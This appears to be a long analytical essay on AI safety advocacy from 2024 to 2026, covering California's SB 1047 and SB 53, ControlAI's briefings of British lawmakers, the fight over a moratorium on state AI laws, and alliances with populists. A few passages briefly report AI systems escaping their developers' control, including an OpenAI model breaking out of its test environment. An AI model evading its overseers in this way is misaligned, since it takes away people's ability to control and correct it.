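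Arnold thinks that donors have trouble getting honest information because politics depends on alliances whose members recommend one another and keep criticism to themselves. The people who know whether a candidate keeps promises usually belong to such an alliance or fear the candidate's revenge. He proposes independent watchdogs who would investigate candidates and privately tell donors what they learned while a campaign was still raising money quietly. Afterwards they would publish their findings so that everyone could see how good their judgments had been. They would separate what they observed from what they inferred, and would also watch the bloc itself for signs of corruption.

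He wants the watchdogs to work as individuals, because members of an organization feel pressure to protect its reputation. Other people should rally the donors and voters, because few are good at both jobs and rallying tends to cloud a person's judgment. He would give candidates the most credit for things that are hard to fake. A politician who has suffered for standing by a principle, or has passed a useful law, ranks above one who has only promised in public to pass one, and private assurances count least. Public betting markets could estimate whether a candidate will keep a particular promise.

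One reader asked who would watch the watchdogs, and argued that no system of checks can replace people with shared values and good character. Arnold answered that readers could spot-check the published reports, that nearly anyone could become a watchdog, and that the system only had to be good enough to justify giving more money. Another reader doubted that breaking a public promise hurts politicians much, since everyone complains about lying politicians and votes for them anyway. Arnold partly agreed, but thought that going on record about extinction was a meaningful signal because so few politicians would do it.

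Lawsuits are a more practical problem. A watchdog who calls a powerful person untrustworthy may be sued for libel, and a rich organization backing the watchdog is a more attractive target. One reader suggested keeping legal defense money in a separate organization. Arnold said he hadn't thought hard about the details, and that watchdogs would need courage in any case. Another commenter thought the plan addressed the wrong problem, because the movement's proposals were either absurd, like stopping all AI research forever, or easy for others to twist, as when limits on computing power turn into an arms race with China.

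The plan also keeps some of the secrecy that Habryka had objected to. During the quiet period, the donors would know things about a candidate that voters did not. By the time the watchdogs published, the donors would have spent the money and the election might be over. Arnold defends the delay by arguing that rivals who learn of a plan early can work against it, a reason that the people in Washington who asked their friends not to mention effective altruism could also have given.

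## A modest AI bill and blunt briefings of lawmakers, 2024–2026

The 2023 dispute was partly about whether lawmakers would listen to someone who warned them of extinction. Over the next three years, parts of the AI safety movement tried different approaches. In California, several groups sponsored a moderate bill, which its author promoted mostly as protection against cyberattacks and weapons. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI met lawmakers one at a time, told them that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and asked them to sign a public statement.

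### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024 with three sponsoring groups. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that had organized the 2023 statement on extinction. Another was Encode Justice, a youth organization. The third, Economic Security California Action, worried more about the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and liked the bill because it would make cloud companies and AI developers publish their prices.

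The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the strict version of the bill that legislators considered in April. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about ten times as many as the largest existing models were believed to have used, and any other model likely to perform as well. Before training one, a developer had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that couldn't certify this had to add safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

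The sponsors were open with legislators about the fear of extinction. The Center for AI Safety quoted the 2023 statement in its letter of support. The committee's analysts quoted it too, and wrote of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses". But Senator Scott Wiener's publicity was milder. His office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* listed the dangers as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime", and quoted him calling the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure".

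Industry groups opposed even this modest bill. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, since small models can be more harmful than large ones, and that California should leave regulation to the federal government. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, predicted that the bill would entrench the biggest companies. Meta and Google wanted rules for people who misuse AI instead of for developers, according to ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies*. OpenAI also resisted the bill, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

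Wiener made concessions over the summer, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. The amended bill dropped the perjury clause, the bar on starting to train and the rules on prices, and it exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. It was stricter in one respect, requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In late August the Assembly passed the bill 49–15 and the Senate 29–9.

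Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made nearly the same argument in April. He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether anyone was using a model for something risky. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he credited the bill with drawing attention to the danger.

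### What later laws kept

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in January 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53. In June the experts recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the bill that the legislature passed in September was an attempt to put their advice into law. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares both versions of the first bill with the law, based on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

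| | SB 1047, spring 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required unless the developer certified the model as safe | Required | Not required |
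| Release despite an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Forbidden | No ban, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Every year | Not required, but large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
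| Largest fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 also kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. It added a requirement that companies regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the act, as proposed, set a narrower standard of liability than SB 53 because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour incident-reporting deadline that California had given up.

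### Two readings of the veto

Nate Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one drafter told him that events had proved him wrong. The drafter thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker.

Soares drew the opposite conclusion in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a mid-2025 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he leads. He noticed that Senator Ted Cruz described AI regulation as a gift to China, and JD Vance as a way for big companies to keep out competitors. Soares took this to mean that politicians saw an ordinary fight over a growing industry. He thought modest demands had encouraged the misunderstanding, because people can tell something is "fishy" when advocates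 who claim to believe that everyone is going to die propose a bill about annual reports.

His summary of the bill is unfair. He wrote that SB 1047 "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", but the final text also required companies to be able to shut a model down and forbade them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He is closer to right about enforcement. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the largest fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company racing to build superintelligence might well have risked those fines.

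Cruz's and Vance's remarks are also weak evidence about Sacramento. Both were national Republicans talking about regulation in general, while the California legislators had read about extinction in their own committee's analysis, and 78 of them voted for the bill. Newsom was the one who had to be persuaded, and stricter rules probably would not have won over a governor who thought these were too burdensome. Soares later recalled expecting that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public debate. If he remembers correctly, he and the drafter partly disagreed about the bill's purpose.

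Soares conceded that the evidence fit both views. SB 53 helps a little in deciding between them. It uses the same computing threshold that Newsom had blamed for a false sense of security, so that objection can't have been decisive. The bill's lighter duties probably mattered more, which supports the drafter's view, though Newsom may also have preferred a bill based on advice he had commissioned.

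But the weaker law, SB 53, describes the danger more plainly. The legislature's findings for SB 1047 mentioned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Its findings for SB 53 also list "loss of control", and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer. Soares had recommended both franker language and stronger demands, and California adopted some of the franker language after dropping many of the stronger demands.

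### The reception of a blunt book

Soares's best evidence that people would listen was the early response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the book came out in September 2025, he and Yudkowsky sent it to possible endorsers, including about seven national security professionals. Five of them praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry also responded well.

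Soares helpfully described the failures. Few of the celebrities they wrote to without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. The security professionals are the most interesting group because he reported how many he had asked, but seven people are not many. Endorsing a book is also a small commitment, since someone can think it important without agreeing that building superintelligence would kill everyone.

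The endorsements surprised the drafter of SB 1047, who said they were "slightly breaking" the drafter's model of the Overton window. But the drafter wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, because a message that worked in 2025 might have failed two years earlier.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. Its sales show that a blunt warning could find a large audience. They are weaker evidence about legislators, who have to defend their views to voters and colleagues.

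### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024, with about three people working on the campaign and no contacts in Parliament. They emailed lawmakers to ask for meetings. In the meetings, they explained the risk of extinction "without mincing words", as the group's director, Andrea Miotti (2026), put it, and then asked the lawmaker to support a public statement. The group later asked lawmakers who supported the statement to speak in debates or propose legislation.

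The aim was to make enough governments fear superintelligence for them to prohibit it by treaty, much as they restrict nuclear weapons. Miotti reasons that countries won't accept the burdens of such a treaty unless their leaders understand why they need it. On this view, a legislator who backs a good bill out of worry about hacking is a less reliable ally, because they may lose interest once somebody fixes the hacking.

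By January 2026 more than 110 British lawmakers had signed. By May 5 there were 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group was also working in three other countries:

| Country | Staff doing the briefings | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | About 3 | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 |
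| Canada | 1 | 100 lawmakers in about nine months |
| Germany | 1 | Together with Canada, more than 100 lawmakers by March 2026 |
| United States | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months |

About half of the British lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 80 signatures, so dozens of the signers must have joined in some other way, unless many meetings included several lawmakers. Mass email seems to account for few of them. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 messages, which brought in an estimated five to ten signatures.

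The statement was much milder than the briefings. The signers noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company executives had called the risk of extinction a global priority. They agreed that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", praised specialized AI for its benefits to science and medicine, and urged the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. They did not call for the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants, or say that they themselves expected extinction. ControlAI was candid about the danger and moderate in what it asked for, a combination that Leahy and Alfour's critics had defended in 2023.

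Signers could therefore want different things. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her warning that companies are racing toward a technology they admit could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and wanted both "serious and significant investment" in British AI and official recognition of the threat. This is another incompletely theorized agreement, and it could break down if Britain ever had a chance to lead in AI development.

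Some signers also raised the issue in Parliament. The Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties. The amendment would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and would require a report on what could cause one, including superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May. In Canada, the briefings led to a series of parliamentary hearings at which Miotti, Leahy and others testified.

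### A comparison with eight campaigns

Whether 125 signatures in sixteen months is a lot depends on what other campaigns achieve. In 2026 lgonza, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, including campaigns for climate laws, a network of Conservative environmentalists, a charity that lobbies on global poverty, and a pledge on Palestine for local councillors. The two gathered figures on how many people each campaign recruited, how long it took, how many staff it used and what advantages it started with. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient, and that donors should give it more money.

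They were not neutral. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. Much of their data came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They disclosed all this and asked readers for criticism.

Their headline figure adds together members of the Commons (MPs), members of the Lords and legislators from the smaller parliaments. ControlAI looks less exceptional if one counts only MPs, who face voters and hold most of the power:

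| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | About 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 |

By this measure ControlAI matched one campaign and was well behind two. But the other campaigns had advantages. Zero Hour had some 75,000 registered supporters, and Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. Most voters wanted a referendum on Europe before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and the parliamentary motion it promoted committed MPs who signed it to little. ControlAI was introducing an idea that was new to many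 of its listeners. Lgonza and the co-author are right to allow for that, but no formula can show how much it should count.

The Big Ask also led to a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, three and a half years after the campaign's launch. ControlAI had had less time and faced better-connected opponents. In the fifteen months to the end of 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings with ministers, while ControlAI had about one. lgonza and the co-author present this gap as a sign of how much the group achieved against the odds. The gap also suggests a limit to the strategy, because ministers decide which bills the government introduces, and most of ControlAI's supporters were not ministers.

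### Whether bluntness caused the support

Many lawmakers listened when ControlAI talked about extinction, and more than a hundred signed a statement that mentioned it. This refutes the claim that lawmakers will dismiss anyone who brings it up. It is harder to show that bluntness worked better than a softer approach would have, because no comparable group of lawmakers heard a softer one.

The people in the meetings had also chosen to come. Suppose a campaign writes to 1,000 lawmakers, meets the 160 who accept, and gets 80 signatures. Half of those it met signed, but only 8% of those it approached did. The other 840 may include most of the lawmakers who find the subject absurd. Some of the 80 might have signed after reading only a one-page email.

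For a fair test, the campaign would randomly divide the lawmakers who accept a briefing. Half would hear about extinction and half about hacking or biological weapons, and the campaign would ask everyone to sign the same statement. A year later, it could check who had spoken in a debate or voted for a bill. Researchers have run randomized tests of warnings on ordinary citizens, but ControlAI's figures do not come from a trial of this kind.

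Progress in AI may also have been a cause, since lawmakers were watching the technology improve during the same months. In Britain, though, the most dramatic events came after most of the signatures. The campaign had more than 110 by January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April and an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in July. At the end of July, Ahmed put the total at "more than 125". Sign-ups seem to have slowed as the news became more alarming, perhaps because the most receptive lawmakers had already signed and the staff had turned to legislation.

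Events seem to have mattered more in the United States. At a House roundtable in April 2026, many members brought up Mythos, and Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). By September, lawmakers of both parties were proposing policies amid fears that developers would lose control of their models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) traced those fears to recent cyber incidents.

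Blunt testimony had some effect in Congress even before Mythos. At a House hearing in June 2025, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned about superintelligence. In response, Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called it one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of the members. Like Romney's reaction in 2023, these responses count against the idea that such warnings always fail.

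The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has tried to measure the change by counting members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. By mid-2026 its tracker listed 39 members (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats), about 7% of Congress, up from a handful in early 2023. The count is cumulative, so it rises even if most members mention the subject only once.

Another count, in *What Washington Says About AGI*, found roughly 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Some of them, including the Republicans Rick Crawford of Arkansas and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, worried only that China might build it first. One AI model searched for each member's public statements and another scored them, and the person who ran the exercise warned that the results were noisy. Still, a rising number of legislators who talk about AGI is not always good news for the movement, because a legislator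 who believes that superintelligence is coming may want to win the race to build it rather than slow it down.

Signatures and speeches are also much easier to get than laws. The 78 California legislators who voted for SB 1047 supported fines and a ban on dangerous releases, over the objections of some of the state's richest companies. Judged by votes on legislation, the moderate campaign persuaded lawmakers to do more than ControlAI had, and SB 53 is now in force. But SB 53 does not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the moderate campaign did not seek support for a law that would.

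### Reports of private agreement

Both sides of this argument rely on reports of what politicians say in private. Soares describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Advocates of caution have their own stories. Jimenez, for example, had heard about someone who lost credibility in a congressional office by mentioning extinction.

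Readers should discount such reports, especially the encouraging ones. Politicians are good at seeming to agree with visitors, and they can say "I take this very seriously" without committing to anything. The visitor wants to believe it, and gains standing among colleagues and donors by seeming to have a powerful friend. People who leave a meeting with good news are more likely to talk about it, and confidentiality keeps anyone else from checking. Discouraging reports can be biased too, since an advocate who never mentioned extinction has a reason to believe that mentioning it would have gone badly.

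Public actions by politicians are better evidence, because politicians can suffer for them. In mid-2025 Soares wrote that no member of Congress who had privately praised his book was willing to endorse it openly. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

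## Alliances with populists on the right and left, 2025–2026

Sanders and Steve Bannon were on the same side of a fight over state AI laws fourteen months before Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence. Unions, child-safety groups, Republican governors and AI safety groups were also on that side, which won almost unanimously in the Senate. The AI safety movement has argued ever since about whether to seek out such allies, who have far more voters behind them but mostly worry about other things.

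### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main budget bill by a single vote. One clause barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, Congress had often replaced state laws with national ones, but had almost never blocked them without offering a replacement, as this clause did.

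A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but everything in it has to affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for expanding internet access. A state that took any of it would have to stop enforcing its AI laws or risk losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion program as well.

Opponents gave very different reasons. The AFL-CIO (2025) and about thirty other labor organizations wrote to senators about secret algorithms that set nurses' schedules and software that steals performers' likenesses. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared for a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing state powers. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill without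 noticing the clause, now defended states' rights and refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Some religious conservatives disliked the technology itself. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors".

The AI safety groups wanted to protect states' power to regulate AI because they still had a chance of passing state laws such as New York's RAISE Act. But they didn't always give this reason. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes ten opponents, none of whom mentions extinction. Encode, the youth organization that had sponsored SB 1047, warned about deepfake pornography and scams aimed at the elderly. Whoever compiled the list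 chose the quotations, so Encode may well have told senators more.

The moratorium nearly survived. On June 29 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who cared about child safety and musicians' rights, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt laws on those subjects. That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work, because even exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, and Bannon and his allies called Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal the next day. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed her amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 early on July 1. According to Inside Privacy, Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

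The opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium on most other AI laws once she thought children and artists were protected. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives AI safety groups a lot of credit for changing her mind, but calls the result more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety. Its author thinks a moratorium only on laws about extreme risks would probably have passed.

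That is a plausible guess, and it also shows how much the movement gained from its allies. Three months later California enacted SB 53, a law about catastrophic risk, which few of those allies had been thinking of. The House version of the moratorium would have made the law unenforceable, while the Senate version would have let California keep it by turning down the broadband money.

House leaders tried again that autumn, this time through the annual defense bill. The AFL-CIO protested in another letter, and the attempt failed. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to the same mix of child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the Republican Party, AI safety advocates and the left.

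### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of cooperation in 2021, though among scholars rather than with political figures such as Bannon. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about much more advanced AI. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, and thought it suitable when the parties can't settle their underlying disagreement soon but share an urgent practical problem. For example, both camps could support limits on military AI, one to protect civilians today and the other to keep control of future machines.

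Stix and Maas also described how such agreements go wrong. Because the parties haven't discussed their reasons, they may not know where their agreement ends, and it can break down suddenly when circumstances change. An early deal on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. And the parties may agree only on words, such as "responsible AI", that commit nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore advised limiting agreements to concrete policies.

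The moratorium met both conditions and avoided the last problem, since all the allies wanted the Senate to delete the same clause. People can agree to stop a policy more easily than they can agree on an alternative. A nurses' union and a pastor can both want states to keep their powers while disagreeing about how states should use them.

The movement's next broad alliance formed around a much vaguer demand. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had also lobbied against the moratorium, published a one-sentence call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signers included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, Obama's former national security adviser Susan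 Rice and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The organizers wanted to reach Trump's supporters, according to *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025). More than 50,000 people eventually signed, and the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group to sign an open letter about AI safety.

The signers did not all mean the same thing by the statement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "turn us all into slop junkies" and sell advertising. The statement also did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus or how to measure public support. Signers who want a permanent ban could break with Russell as soon as a company produced a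 convincing safety test.

But the organizers were candid. The statement's preamble listed the loss of jobs, freedom and dignity, threats to national security and "even potential human extinction". Anyone who joined because of jobs could see that others had joined because they feared extinction. Bannon and Beck signed anyway, so at least some populists will join even when the organizers state the movement's main reason openly.

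### Humans First

In March 2026 a few dozen people met in a New York church hall under the name Humans First. They included Joe Allen and Jeremy Ornstein. Ornstein had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. The meeting was meant to show that people of any politics could oppose the AI companies together. A month later the group announced that it now consisted of "grassroots conservatives". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize Trump's rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. She said that left and right operate too differently for a joint organization to work.

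In May, Humans First published the letter from Bannon and other Trump allies that called for testing before release. The same day, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the group had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early funding from Open Philanthropy. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said that somebody had packaged a regulatory program to sell to conservatives. Other Trump allies wondered whether the group was "astroturf", a campaign that wealthy interests run but present as the work of ordinary citizens.

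Kremer replied, "I'm not for sale." She said the group had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, whom she did not know. She said she had become involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children.

Both accounts could be true. A group can start with money from an AI safety funder and later be led by someone sincere who has never met the funder. The signers also didn't need to be paid to distrust AI companies, since Bannon had fought the moratorium the summer before. But Republicans who learned about the group's origins from a newspaper had reason to wonder what else they hadn't heard. Humans First could have made the story much less interesting by disclosing those origins before the newspaper did.

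### The data center moratorium

The movement's most important ally on the left is Sanders. In December 2025, more than 200 groups led by the environmental organization Food and Water Watch asked for a national moratorium on building AI data centers, and Sanders was the first lawmaker to support them, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium, but he had supported the idea before the Berkeley meeting, so Yudkowsky and Soares did not persuade him of it.

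The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) does reflect the movement's fears. Its findings quote Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", the October statement on superintelligence, and predictions of mass unemployment. They also note that one data center in Louisiana will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

Supporters of data center moratoriums want quite different things. The table shows the reasons they have given and, in the last column, an offer that might satisfy each of them.

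| Supporter | Stated reasons | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Slowing AI down, protecting workers, "the future of humanity" | Federal approval of AI products, and a share of the profits for the public |
| Ocasio-Cortez | Surveillance of immigrants and citizens, sexual deepfakes, electric bills | National rules against these harms |
| Food and Water Watch and its partners | Electric bills and the climate | Clean power, paid for by the companies |
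| 115 groups opposing data centers on public lands | Water, energy, the environment, legal and Tribal concerns | Building on private land |
| Someone who fears extinction | Less computing power for training dangerous models | Enforceable limits on those models, wherever the computers are |

*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) gives each sponsor's reasons. The public-lands campaign came later, in November, and *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes it as a conservation effort.

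Whether a moratorium would lower the risk of extinction depends on how much AI progress comes from new computers. Suppose a company triples its computing power every year, and better methods double what it can do with each computer. Its effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. If construction stops but the methods keep improving, it grows only fourfold in two years. The company would advance much more slowly, but it would still advance. It could also shift computers from serving customers to research.

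Sanders's bill goes further than most. It stops companies from upgrading existing data centers and bans the export of AI chips to countries without comparable laws, so American companies could not avoid it by building abroad. China could still use its own chips. More than 100 American communities have passed local moratoriums, but these do much less, because a developer can build in the next county. A ban that covers only public lands has the same weakness. A local ban could still benefit residents, but it would probably do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

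The alliance could also fall apart before the bill achieves anything. Its moratorium would last until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity prices, the environment, local consent and union labor. A company that pays for its own power and hires union electricians has met several of those demands without making its models any safer. Organized labor is already divided between white-collar workers who oppose data centers and construction workers who build them, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Nichols's *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (2026) reports that AI companies and unions started a joint group in September to work with governments on standards for the centers. The electricians' and ironworkers' unions had signed the AFL-CIO's letter against the moratorium on state laws, but their members have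 good reason to oppose a moratorium on construction.

The later bill to ban superintelligence, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas published on September 23, is much closer to what the movement wants. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy humanity, and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance in Congress.

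This change of target suggests that an ally whose first concerns are workers and billionaires can come to share the fear of extinction. But when Sanders announced the ban, he cited the summer's incidents, in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, and those may have influenced him more than anything he heard in Berkeley. Few leading Democrats have followed him. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked possible presidential candidates about his proposed pause. None supported it, and almost none criticized it. "A pause is fine — but then what?" asked Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago.

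### Whether to build a popular movement

Alex McCoy, who ran left-wing outreach at Humans First before it became a conservative group, thinks the movement must ally with people who have other worries. He argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI law and that organized groups of voters will decide what is in it. He calls job losses, surveillance and data centers "symptoms" of a larger problem, which is that a small group of billionaires is gathering enormous power with nobody to restrain them. He thinks this is also why they could build something that kills everyone. On this view, the movement can talk about jobs without changing the subject.

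John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, makes a more tactical argument. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks the movement has to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is worried about his office job, the teenager talks to ChatGPT all day, and a data center is going up behind the school. An advocate could start with any of these concerns and move on to the AI companies' admission that they don't know how to control what they are building.

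Supporters of these alliances can argue that a movement focused on existential risk alone would attract few people. In March 2026, a protest against the AI race in San Francisco, at which Soares spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Most of the protesters interviewed for Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* were mainly afraid of AI taking over and killing people. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

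Leicht draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of interest. If hardly anyone joins because of extinction, he expects the movement's members to drop it. In September 2025 Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, gave several reasons:

- **Changing demands.** Nobody knows yet which safety policies will work, so experts have to keep revising their proposals. A movement that had formed around limits on training a model as powerful as GPT-4 would already be out of date. But people who have marched for a demand tend to feel betrayed when their leaders drop it.
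- **Invisible results.** Campaigners for road safety can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits if the number doesn't fall. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so members will judge success by something else.
- **Capture.** Anger at technology companies, environmental worries and fear for jobs are easier to organize around, and could take over. Politicians could then satisfy the crowd with a law that does nothing about the most dangerous models.
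- **Lost credibility.** Politicians respect public opposition to AI because they think it is genuine. If they find that safety funders organized some of it, they may dismiss the rest. Experts with the same funders would also get the blame for anything foolish a protester does.

Leicht's prediction about credibility came true fairly quickly for Humans First. His point about changing demands is weaker, because a ban on superintelligence is simple enough to put on a banner and doesn't depend on how much computing power this year's models use. The October statement, which appeared a month after his essay, has given the movement a stable demand, though anyone who had to enforce a ban would have trouble with the word "superintelligence".

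He still recommends appealing to the public, but through separate organizations that each speak for one group, such as young people, artists or workers. He credits Encode for combining its youth brand with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Humans First moved in this direction when it stopped trying to represent both left and right. Separate groups are less likely to absorb one another's causes, but they find it harder to act together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking screenwriters, neighbors of a data center and researchers who write about superintelligence.

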